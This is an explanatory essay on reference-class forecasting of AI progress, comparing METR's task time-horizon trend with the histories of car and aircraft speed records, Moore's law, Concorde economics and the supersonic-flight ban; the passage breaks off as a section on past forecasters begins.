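# What the history of vehicle speeds and Moore's law says about forecasting AI progress

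## What is reference-class reasoning, and why look to cars, aircraft and chips?

People often forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with older technologies. Cars and aircraft got faster for decades before their speeds more or less stopped rising, while computer chips kept improving long after people first predicted they would stop. Both those who expect AI to keep advancing and those who expect it to level off cite such histories.

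The chart they argue over most comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots each AI model's release date against the length of software task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, the paper calculated, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to a later version of METR's data and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. The next model released did not follow that curve, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't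 Save You*. However, Ge and colleagues had fitted the curve to show that the data alone could rule out neither continued exponential growth nor a plateau, not to make a rigorous forecast.

So people turn to precedent. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), compared METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and raised the question of what it would mean if the AI curve kept climbing in the same way. On the other side, the blog post *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* cites cars, whose top speed rose from about 10 miles per hour in the late 1800s to 240 in 1993 but has since reached only 308, and the extra speed is of no use on roads with speed limits. The post's title disputes the slogan, repeated by Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential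 (in Charts)*, that today's AI is the worst you will ever use.

### Inside view and outside view

The vocabulary for this kind of argument comes from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated their own team a little below average. The team finished the book eight years later.

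The other curriculum teams are a *reference class*, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The 40 percent is a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred within that class. A forecaster who works from similar past cases takes the *outside view*, while one who works from the details of the case itself, here the outline, the chapters done and the people involved, takes the *inside view*. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is known about the particular case. For example, one might guess the height of an unknown New York woman from the city's average, then raise the guess on learning that her son is a basketball star.

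Kahneman was struck that Fox had known the relevant facts all along and had still guessed about two years. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo in 1993, treats this as a general habit of thinking of one's own problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Kahneman does not count the textbook as proof, though. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and he defends the outside view only when the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Choosing one is fairly easy for a textbook but harder for AI, which belongs to many classes at once (software, general-purpose machinery, heavily promoted products, exponential trends of any kind), each with its own base rate. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

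### Three uses of history

In *Forecasting the Future*, Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute and one of the best-known futurologists of the Cold War, names simple extrapolation from current trends and the use of historical examples as the two most important forecasting methods. He knew that colleagues found extrapolation crude, but he replied that journalists using it had often forecast better than skilled scientists and engineers. Experts, he argued, have trouble allowing for inventions that nobody has made yet, because if they knew how to make them, they would already be doing so.

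We can treat Kahn's historical examples as a sample and count them, or we can reason from a single example. Extrapolation is a third way to use history, and people arguing about AI slip from one use to another.

A forecaster can extend a trend from its own past without looking at any other technology. In April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 could manage tasks of about 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings, so at seven months per doubling AI would reach it in early 2029. Kwa and colleagues, allowing for error, gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. But progress had sped up in the recent data, and at four months per doubling the date moves up to mid-2027. Kahn illustrates the same problem with a country whose economy grew by 2 percent a year for a long time and by 6 percent in the last decade. Which rate to extend depends on what the analyst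 believes caused the change. For AI, the recent, faster rate predicted better, at least over the following year. Starting from 110 minutes, seven-month doubling gives about six hours by April 2026, and four-month doubling gives about fifteen. One Useful Thing puts the actual figure at 17 hours.

This sort of extension is an inside view rather than an outside view. Kahneman classifies his own team's projection from the pace of its first chapters the same way. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* warns that people also apply the two terms to several other contrasts.

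To do what Fox did, an AI forecaster would take a base rate from many trends. Suppose the forecaster collected 60 technologies whose performance had grown exponentially for seven years, and found that 15 of them flattened within the next five. The starting estimate for AI would then be a 25 percent chance of flattening within five years. That estimate would depend on how the forecaster chose the technologies. Fox worked from memory, which was good enough to reveal an error of several years in the schedule for a textbook. But a list of technologies made from memory would contain mostly famous ones, which are famous partly because of how they turned out.

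An analogy with a single trend can't show how often trends flatten. Whether AI progress will follow that trend depends on whether the same causes are at work. The blog post about cars does suggest causes by comparing horsepower to computing power, fuel to training data, and the speed limit to the modest needs of someone who wants a courteous email. If good training data is running out, that is a reason to expect slower progress, with or without the comparison to cars. The post also treats AI progress as having already hit a wall, but METR's measurements did not show one. According to One Useful Thing, they doubled eight times between GPT-4 and the spring of 2026.

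### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Three formulas cover most of the curves in these disputes. In each, *y* is the performance of the technology and *t* is time.

- Linear growth adds a constant amount per period: y = a + bt.
- Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor per period: y = a · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time.
- Logistic growth starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling K and flattens there: y = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d)). The date m is the *inflection point*, at which y has reached half of K and the curve stops steepening.

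The logistic curve is often called the S-curve, or sigmoid, in popular arguments. In the table, all three series start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles every period, and the logistic one starts with the same doubling time but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 |
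| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 15 | 16,384 | 942 |

Through period 4 the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 1 percent, far less than the error in most measurements of technology. By period 10 the exponential value is twice the logistic one, and by period 14 it is 17 times as large. The early figures also contain almost no information about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the logistic value in period 4 only from 15.8 to 16.0. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the AI data, since tiny differences in the points produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

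The scale of the vertical axis also affects how a trend looks. On an ordinary scale, exponential growth looks flat for most of the chart and then shoots up near the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart ends. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so going from 1 to 10 takes as much room as going from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a slowdown shows up early as a bend in the line. In the table, the logistic series makes its largest gain, 302, between periods 8 and 10, so its growth looks stronger than ever on an ordinary scale. But the series multiplied by only 2.5 over those two periods, compared with 4 at the start, and a logarithmic scale shows that slowdown as a clear bend.

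The scale also affects how curves are fitted. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of METR's figures, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the figures themselves, so an error of one minute counts the same for a model that manages two-second tasks as for one that manages two-hour tasks. As a result, the latest few models determine nearly the whole shape of the curve. This partly explains why the two groups disagreed about whether growth had begun to slow, despite using much the same data.

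No choice of scale shows what would make a curve bend, a question Kahn considered extremely important. He expected world population and output to follow S-curves, flattening because billions of people would choose smaller families and less work, not because of famine or exhausted resources. In another text, from the Hudson Institute, he observes that almost any trend eventually levels out or provokes opposing forces, and he lists envelope curves as one kind of extrapolation. An envelope curve runs over the top of successive S-curves, each for a different technology that does the same job, and it can keep rising while every technology beneath it flattens.

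### How METR measures a time horizon

AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, with automatic scoring. The researchers then fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to each AI's results, where p is the chance of success, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. (σ is the logistic function again, but here it describes how a single AI's success varies with task length, which has no bearing on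 whether progress over the years levels off.) GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The horizon doesn't apply to every two-hour job, because the tested tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The horizon at 80% reliability is four to six times shorter, but it has doubled at nearly the same pace.

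By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. People still disagree about extrapolating the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from benchmark scores, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work.

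### Why speed and chips

Vehicle speeds and transistor counts are popular comparisons partly because their records are long. The car series covers about 140 years and the chip series about 60, while METR's covers seven. Their units are also clear. Miles per hour and transistors per chip are physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that changes with the method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from two minutes to 30. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on a logarithmic chart.

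The series have clear units, but they grew by different amounts and at different rates. The top speed of cars has risen about 31-fold since the first Benz, which is five doublings. Fifty years of Moore's law, at two years per doubling, is 25 doublings. The time horizon went from two seconds to 17 hours in seven years, which is about fifteen doublings. That pace helps explain why Thompson used the phrase "Moore's Law of AI" when explaining METR's chart to newcomers. For cars, the number of doublings also depends on the measure. By the blog post's own figures, engine power rose from 0.75 horsepower to 3,000, a factor of 4,000 or about twelve doublings, while top speed doubled five times.

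Most importantly, the two histories seem to have ended in opposite ways, so each side of the argument can cite one. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) compared them when discussing whether generative AI was slowing down. It noted that critics had regularly declared Moore's law dead just before a manufacturing breakthrough revived it, while airliners are barely faster than they were in the 1960s. Airliners are also far safer, more fuel-efficient and cheaper to run, so whether aviation reached a plateau may depend on whether it is judged by speed or by safety and running costs.

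## How fast did cars and aircraft become, and why did they stop getting faster?

Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s, but the fastest aircraft kept getting faster until 1976 and the fastest car until 1997. The date at which vehicles reached a plateau, a long period with little improvement, therefore depends on which speed we count. A *record speed* is the fastest anyone has achieved, and a *service speed* is the speed at which vehicles normally run. The two levelled off mostly for different reasons.

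### The records

On their first flight, in December 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew into a headwind at about 7 mph over the ground and an estimated 31 mph through the air. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record, just under 26 mph, in 1906. Jules Védrines passed 100 mph in 1912 and George Stainforth passed 400 in 1931. In April 1939 Fritz Wendel reached 469 mph in a Messerschmitt with a piston engine and a propeller. A jet, the Gloster Meteor, set the next official record, 606 mph, in November 1945. Jets passed 1,000 mph in 1956 and 2,000 in 1965. On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 2,193 mph, and nobody has beaten that official record in the fifty years since.

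*Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, divides the series at 1956. In March of that year the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year until then, and rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The table below divides the official series into shorter periods and adds the percentage growth.

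| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Gain per year (mph) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 15 | 26% |
| 1913–1939 | 127 to 469 | 13 | 5.3% |
| 1939–1955 | 469 to 822 | 22 | 3.5% |
| 1955–1965 | 822 to 2,070 | 129 | 10% |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 11 | 0.5% |
| 1976–2026 | 2,193 to 2,193 | 0 | 0% |

In miles per hour, speed records rose by far the fastest in the decade before they almost stopped rising. The earliest records grew faster in percentage terms, but the 10 percent annual growth in that last decade was the highest since before the First World War. Someone plotting the records on a logarithmic scale in 1965 would have seen the line getting steeper, with no sign that growth was about to slow.

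The jump in 1956 depends partly on which flights are counted. AI Impacts counted only official records, by which the Delta 2 made 19 years of progress at once. But Chuck Yeager had flown the rocket-powered Bell X-1 at 891 mph in November 1947, on a secret flight that didn't qualify, and no official record exceeded that speed until the Delta 2's. The Delta 2 was 241 mph faster than Yeager's flight a little over eight years earlier, a gain of about 29 mph a year. That is faster than the earlier trend, but it isn't much of a leap. Speeds grew rapidly in the decade after 1956 whether or not Yeager's flight is counted.

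Land vehicles had an even shorter burst of growth in speed. In December 1898 Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat drove an electric car at 39 mph outside Paris, and within five months the record was 66. Louis Rigolly passed 100 mph in 1904, Henry Segrave 200 in 1927 and Malcolm Campbell 300 in 1935. Growth then slowed, and the record rose only from 368 mph in 1939 to 403 in July 1964, when Donald Campbell set the last absolute record in a car whose engine turned its wheels. Jet cars took over that autumn. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts growth at 1.8 mph a year before the switch to jets and 164 mph a year after it. The higher figure covers only the thirteen months from October 1964 to November 1965, when three rival American drivers raised the record from 413 to 601 mph. It took another 32 years to add the next 162 mph. On 15 October 1997 Andy Green drove ThrustSSC, a car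 with two fighter-jet engines, at 763 mph, slightly faster than sound, and that record also still stands.

Rail records are more recent. A modified French TGV ran at 357 mph in 2007, and a Japanese maglev, a train that magnets hold above its track, reached 375 mph in 2015. A steam locomotive had reached 112.5 mph in 1893, according to Freethink's *Why has no one broken the land speed record for 25 years?*, and cars did not overtake trains until 1906.

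AI Impacts traced the fastest Atlantic crossings back to Columbus. The steamship Oregon averaged 18.6 knots in 1884, about three times the speed of Columbus's second voyage. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, a gain equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973, and an SR-71 crossed at 1,569 knots a year later. The series kept rising because aeroplanes replaced ships, which makes it an envelope curve of the kind Kahn described.

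### The speeds people actually travel at

Airliner speeds rose quickly until the first jets, then increased little through the 1990s. According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the cruising speed of Boeing and Douglas propeller aircraft tripled over about twenty years, from about 100 to 300 knots (115 to 345 mph). The first generation of jets, at the end of the 1950s, cruised at about 450 knots. Most of the fleet in the 1990s cruised at about 500 knots, which was only about 11 percent faster. The report forecast no significant increase for another fifty years, for reasons of physics and cost.

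The service speed of airliners therefore nearly stopped rising at the end of the 1950s, when the speed record was only halfway through the decade in which it rose fastest. By 1976 the fastest jet flew almost four times as fast as an ordinary airliner, and speed records would have been a very misleading guide to how fast passengers would soon fly.

The average speed of cars on ordinary roads levelled off much earlier. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) estimates that the average speed of an American car has stayed at about 40 kilometres per hour, or 25 mph, since 1935. The estimate rests on two figures that barely changed, the 9,000 to 10,000 miles a car covers each year and the roughly one hour a day it spends moving. If the figure for driving time is inaccurate, the estimate could hide a modest rise. But average road speeds did not rise anywhere near as much as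 the land speed record, which increased more than two-and-a-half-fold over the same period.

French TGVs run at up to 200 mph on the newer lines, but some railways have lowered their top service speeds. The Shanghai maglev carried passengers at 268 mph for years, until its operator cut the maximum to 186 mph in 2021. China reduced the top speed of its high-speed trains to 186 mph in 2011 to save energy and lower running costs, although it later raised the limit again on some lines.

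### Why each extra mile per hour costs more than the last

A vehicle that goes twice as fast runs into twice as much air every second, and it has to push that air aside twice as quickly. The force of the air against it, called drag, is therefore four times as large. Drag is ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of the air, A is the frontal area of the vehicle, v is its speed and C is a number that depends on its shape. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the power needed to overcome drag is ½ρCAv³. A vehicle therefore needs eight times the power to go twice as fast, and twice the power makes it only 26 percent faster.

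The land records fit this fairly well. In 1902 Henri Fournier drove a 60-horsepower Mors at 77 mph, and in 1964 Donald Campbell's Bluebird reached 403 mph with 4,000 horsepower. Bluebird was 5.3 times as fast, so with the same shape and size it would have needed about 146 times the power, or 8,700 horsepower. It had less than half of that, mainly because its designers had reduced its drag. The same rule explains why, in the blog post about cars, engine power doubled about twelve times but top speed only five. Twelve doublings of power give four doublings of speed, and better shapes can account for the fifth.

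Aircraft can get around part of this by climbing. At 11 kilometres the air is about 40 percent as dense as at 3 kilometres. A wing must move about 1.6 times as fast through the thinner air to hold up the same weight, but the drag at this higher speed is no greater. An aircraft that climbs can therefore fly faster without using more energy per mile, as long as its engines still work at that height. Propeller airliners went from cruising at about 3 kilometres to about 7.5, and long-range jets settled at 10.5 to 11.5, according to GRID-Arendal.

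This works only below the speed of sound. Pressure changes travel through air at that speed, so the air ahead of a slower aircraft begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Near the speed of sound, the air doesn't have time to move aside and shock waves form. These take energy from the aircraft, and C, roughly constant until then, can double or more. Engineers express speed as a Mach number, the ratio of an aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The speed of sound falls with temperature, from about 761 mph at sea level to 660 mph in the cold air at 11 kilometres. Because air accelerates as it passes over a wing, shock waves start to form there before the aircraft reaches Mach 1. Modern long-range airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the steepest part of the rise in drag. At 11 kilometres that is 561 mph, or 488 knots, the level at which service speeds stopped rising.

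Past Mach 1 the drag coefficient falls again, but not to its subsonic level. In *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described a new supersonic wing that produced 9 to 10 times as much lift as drag, about 20 percent better than Concorde's. The ratio for an ordinary jet airliner is 17 or more, so a supersonic airliner needs roughly twice the thrust to carry the same weight. The office estimated that even an advanced design would burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic jet of equal size.

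### Heat

When a fast aircraft brings air to a stop against its nose, the air's energy of motion turns into heat. The stopped air reaches a temperature of T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number. This formula follows from the conservation of energy. If the aircraft flies at speed v, each kilogram of air has an energy of motion of v²/2 relative to the aircraft, which becomes heat when the air stops. Since v is M times the speed of sound, and the speed of sound is proportional to the square root of T, the added heat is proportional to TM². The properties of air fix the constant at 0.2.

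At 11 kilometres the air is at about 217 K, or −56 °C. At Mach 2 the formula gives 217 × (1 + 0.2 × 4) = 391 K, or 117 °C. At Mach 3.2 it gives 217 × (1 + 0.2 × 10.24) = 661 K, or 388 °C. Most of an aircraft's skin stays somewhat cooler, but the nose and the front edges of the wings come close to these temperatures and stay that hot throughout the flight.

Aluminium, the usual material for airliners, weakens at such temperatures. Concorde's designers chose it anyway, which limited the aircraft to Mach 2.2, where the formula gives 154 °C. Titanium would have allowed Mach 3, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but it was harder and riskier to work with. A faster airliner could therefore have withstood the heat, but it would have been more expensive.

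### How each engine moved the limit

A propeller's blade tips reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does, because they turn as well as move forward. On an aircraft flying at 469 mph, Wendel's 1939 record, blade tips turning at 250 metres per second would move through the air at 326 metres per second, or Mach 0.96 at sea level. At higher speeds, the tips form shock waves, which waste power. In 2017, the record for level flight with a piston engine was 532 mph, only 13 percent above Wendel's. Jets had removed most of the reason to try to go faster with propellers, but such a small gain in 78 years suggests that pre-war designers were already close to the limit.

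A turbojet, which has no propeller, draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out of the back, past a turbine that powers the compressor. Flying faster helps at first because the air arrives already partly compressed, but it also arrives hotter. At Mach 3.2 the air reaches the compressor at up to 388 °C and leaves it much hotter, so burning fuel can add little more heat before the gas is too hot for the turbine blades. The 1976 record, at about Mach 3.3, is near the practical limit for this type of engine.

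A ramjet has no compressor or turbine and uses the aircraft's own speed to compress the air. It can't start from a standstill, so something else has to bring it up to speed. The uncrewed Lockheed X-7 reached Mach 4.3 with ramjets in the 1950s. Ramjets slow the air inside the engine to below the speed of sound before burning fuel in it, and by Mach 6 this slowing alone heats the air to nearly 1,800 K. A scramjet avoids some of that heating by burning fuel in air that is still supersonic. NASA's uncrewed X-43A, launched from another aircraft, flew at 6,755 mph on scramjet power in 2004.

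Rockets carry their own oxygen, so they don't need incoming air and can fly where there is hardly any. William Knight flew the X-15 rocket plane at 4,519 mph in October 1967. But the oxygen usually weighs more than the fuel, and the X-15's engine ran out of propellant within minutes.

Knight flew the X-15 more than twice as fast as the current official record, nine years before that record was set in 1976. His flight doesn't count as an official record because the X-15 could not take off by itself. Physics explains why propeller records stopped near 500 mph and why turbojets are unlikely to go much beyond Mach 3, but not why nobody used another kind of engine to keep the main record rising.

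### Who stopped paying for records

Air forces paid for most of the fast jets but began to lose interest in them in the 1960s. The United States cancelled the XB-70, a supersonic bomber, and Britain cancelled its TSR-2 combat aircraft in 1965 after spending $532 million. By then, ballistic missiles could carry a warhead between continents in about half an hour without a crew. Missiles fired from the ground had made high-flying bombers vulnerable, and satellites could photograph much of what spy planes had. Earlier jet airliners had benefited greatly from military research. In 1980, however, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the military was not actively pursuing an aircraft that could cruise at supersonic speed, so airlines could not expect defence research to produce a suitable engine.

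The airspeed record stopped rising because demand for faster piloted aircraft faded before they reached a physical limit. An uncrewed American glider reached 13,201 mph in 2010, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes part of today's investment in very fast flight to armed forces that want to hit distant targets within minutes. The record looks flat partly because progress moved to uncrewed vehicles, which it doesn't include.

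The land speed record has never had a military use, or much of a commercial one. A wheel-driven car can push only as hard as its tyres grip the ground, which is why the wheel-driven record rose just 15 percent between 1964 and 2018. Jet and rocket cars avoid that problem, but Freethink reports that a lack of money is the main thing that has kept their builders from going faster since 1997. The British Bloodhound car reached 628 mph in a test in 2019, and in 2022 its chief executive said the project needed about $11 million more to attempt 800 and then 1,000 mph. Drivers have also died, including Jessi Combs, who was killed in 2019 on a run at 523 mph.

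Eleven million dollars is a small sum compared with what governments spent on aircraft, but nobody provided it, which suggests that the obstacle was weak demand more than high cost. It is still unproven that 1,000 mph on the ground is possible, since no one has come close.

### Why airliners stayed below the speed of sound

A faster aircraft can carry more passengers a day because it can make more trips. On a long route, a jet flying at Mach 2 or above carries about twice as many passengers a day as a subsonic jet with the same number of seats. Airlines can also carry more passengers by using larger aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment found that nearly all such gains since the first jets had come from size. The wide-body jets of the early 1970s carried far more people than earlier jets at the same speed, so they avoided the rise in drag near Mach 1.

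In the 1950s the British aircraft industry doubted that a supersonic airliner would make money. Early estimates had put the operating cost of a New York to London flight at five times that of existing jets. The British and French governments went ahead with Concorde for other reasons. British officials saw little point in another subsonic airliner when airlines were buying the American Boeing 707 and DC-8, and the French government wanted to build up its high-technology industry.

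In 1965, Britain and France estimated that developing Concorde would cost $400 million. It cost $3.25 billion, and production costs and operating losses added another $0.85 billion. Sales forecasts had ranged from 100 to 500 aircraft. The manufacturers built 14 for sale and sold nine to the British and French state airlines at $80 million each, which brought in $720 million against costs of more than $4 billion. The aircraft had only about 100 seats, and fares on the North Atlantic were up to three times the average coach fare. Even so, flights there were about 70 percent full in the late 1970s, although the average across all routes was slightly under half. Some people would pay for speed, but too few to cover the cost of developing the aircraft.

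Higher fuel prices put supersonic airliners at a greater disadvantage because they burn more fuel than subsonic ones. The office calculated that an advanced supersonic airliner would cost about 1.2 times as much to operate as a subsonic one with fuel at 50 cents a gallon, 1.4 times at $1.30 and 1.5 times at $2. The oil crises of the 1970s came just as Concorde was entering service.

The law also limited aircraft speeds. A supersonic aircraft produces shock waves that people all along its flight path hear as a loud bang, the sonic boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed the routes across the United States and left mainly the oceans. Congress had already canceled an American supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because of fears about noise and damage to the ozone layer. Later studies found that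 the fears about ozone were much exaggerated.

The plateau began before the ban, so the ban doesn't explain it. Airliners had settled just below the speed of sound by the 1960s, and Congress cancelled the American project two years before the ban. Concorde lost money even on the ocean routes that the ban left open. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that airlines might buy about 400 advanced supersonic aircraft by 2010, even if these could fly supersonically only over water. They would have had to be economical and quiet enough near airports, and nobody built such an aircraft.

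Still, law and cost are hard to separate, because a ban on overland routes shrinks the market and a small market raises the cost of each aircraft. Developing Concorde cost $232 million for each of the 14 aircraft built for sale, nearly three times the selling price. Spread over 400 aircraft, it would have been $8 million each. I still think cost mattered first, because the ban came later. Airlines had already stopped near Mach 1 because physics makes costs rise steeply there, and the ban then made that speed harder to exceed.

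### Why cars on roads stopped much earlier

Traffic on ordinary roads has never come close to the speeds that physics allows. The fastest production cars can exceed 300 mph, but stopping distance and crash energy both grow with the square of speed, as drag does. With firm braking on a dry road, a car travels about 70 metres after the driver brakes at 70 mph, and about 280 metres at 140 mph. Governments set speed limits largely for these reasons, but even on stretches of German motorway without a limit, most drivers go much more slowly than their cars can.

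Most journeys are also too short and too crowded for top speed to matter much. Ausubel and colleagues note that about 80 percent of car mileage is within 50 kilometres of home. Doubling a car's speed from 70 to 140 mph would save a little over four minutes on ten miles of empty motorway, and no time at junctions, in queues or while looking for a parking space.

People still want to travel faster. Ausubel and colleagues found that people in very different societies travel for about an hour a day, and when travel gets faster they go farther instead of spending less time on it. In Hong Kong, ferries that took an hour to cross the harbour carried about 300,000 people a day. After tunnels cut the crossing to between five and ten minutes, the number of people crossing rose to 2 million a day. People wanted a shorter journey from door to door, and a tunnel or a new motorway did more for that than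 a more powerful engine. Americans also switched to faster means of transport, from walking and horses to cars and then to aircraft. The distance each person travelled, walking included, grew by 2.7 percent a year, while the average speed of the car hardly changed.

Safety and congestion were the first constraints on car speeds, and speed limits turned part of the safety constraint into law. Engineers have run trains at well over 300 mph, but the 2011 slowdown of China's trains is a fairly direct sign that energy and running costs determine how fast it is worth running them every day.

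### Supersonic flight since 2025

If the ban on supersonic flight over land kept airliners slow, lifting it should bring faster ones back. The United States is now moving to lift it. In June 2025 an executive order told the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December of that year and to set noise standards by June 2027, as National Law Review reports. The agency missed the first deadline. On 2 July 2026 it proposed allowing supersonic flight over land if the boom raises air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). For the American supersonic airliner of the 1960s, the FAA had been willing to accept 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed, nearly 14 times as much.

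The ban applies until the FAA adopts a final rule. The FAA still has to propose standards for take-off and landing noise, and it aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill with the same purpose in March 2026, and the bill was pending in the Senate at the end of June.

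One way to meet the proposed limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the boom can bend away before it reaches the ground. In still air, sound travels at roughly 761 mph at ground level and 660 mph at cruising altitude, which puts the threshold at about Mach 1.15, though wind and temperature can raise or lower it. Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, demonstrated the technique in early 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1. Its planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7 over the sea but slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 over land, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). On a 2,500-mile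 flight across America, cruising at Mach 1.2 instead of 0.85 would save about an hour and twenty minutes, which is useful but far less than the halving of flight times that Concorde offered.

NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59, a one-seat research aircraft with a very long nose, spreads out the shock waves so that they don't merge into a bang. It first flew in October 2025, and NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. By September it had reached Mach 1.53, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). No one has yet shown that it is quiet. National Geographic mentions witnesses who heard only a soft thump in June, but dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* points out that a supersonic chase plane accompanied the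 X-59 on each of its first 25 flights, and that the chase plane's booms drowned out any sound from the X-59. As of November, NASA had not yet measured the sound. Bernd Liebhardt, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, also doubts that the X-59's shape will be enough to soften the more intense booms that aircraft make when they accelerate or turn.

The economic side looks less promising than the legal one. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026) counts 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture from United, American and Japan Airlines. But Rolls-Royce, Boom's engine partner, left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney did not want to take its place. Boom therefore decided to build its own engine, and first ran a prototype's core on 21 November 2026. To help pay for the airliner, it plans to sell a version of the engine as a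 generator for AI data centres. Its first customer, Crusoe, had ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September.

The engine makers turned Boom down while the ban was in force, so their refusals may reflect the law as well as cost. A final rule could still change some minds. But they could have built engines for ocean routes at any time since Concorde, and Overture's design depends on those routes, where it would fly at full speed. Fuel remains a handicap on any route. This suggests that cost is still the main obstacle, and that the ban made it larger. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that Overture would miss its planned 2029 date. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, admitted days later that it might be a year or two late, so airlines are unlikely to find out before 2030 whether enough passengers will pay for it.

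## What did forecasters predict from the speed curves?

Boom is trying to build the kind of aircraft that most of the aviation industry expected to have in service by about 1970. Aircraft had been getting faster for half a century. Some of the people who expected this to continue were turning forecasting into a discipline, and they used aircraft speed as one of their standard examples.

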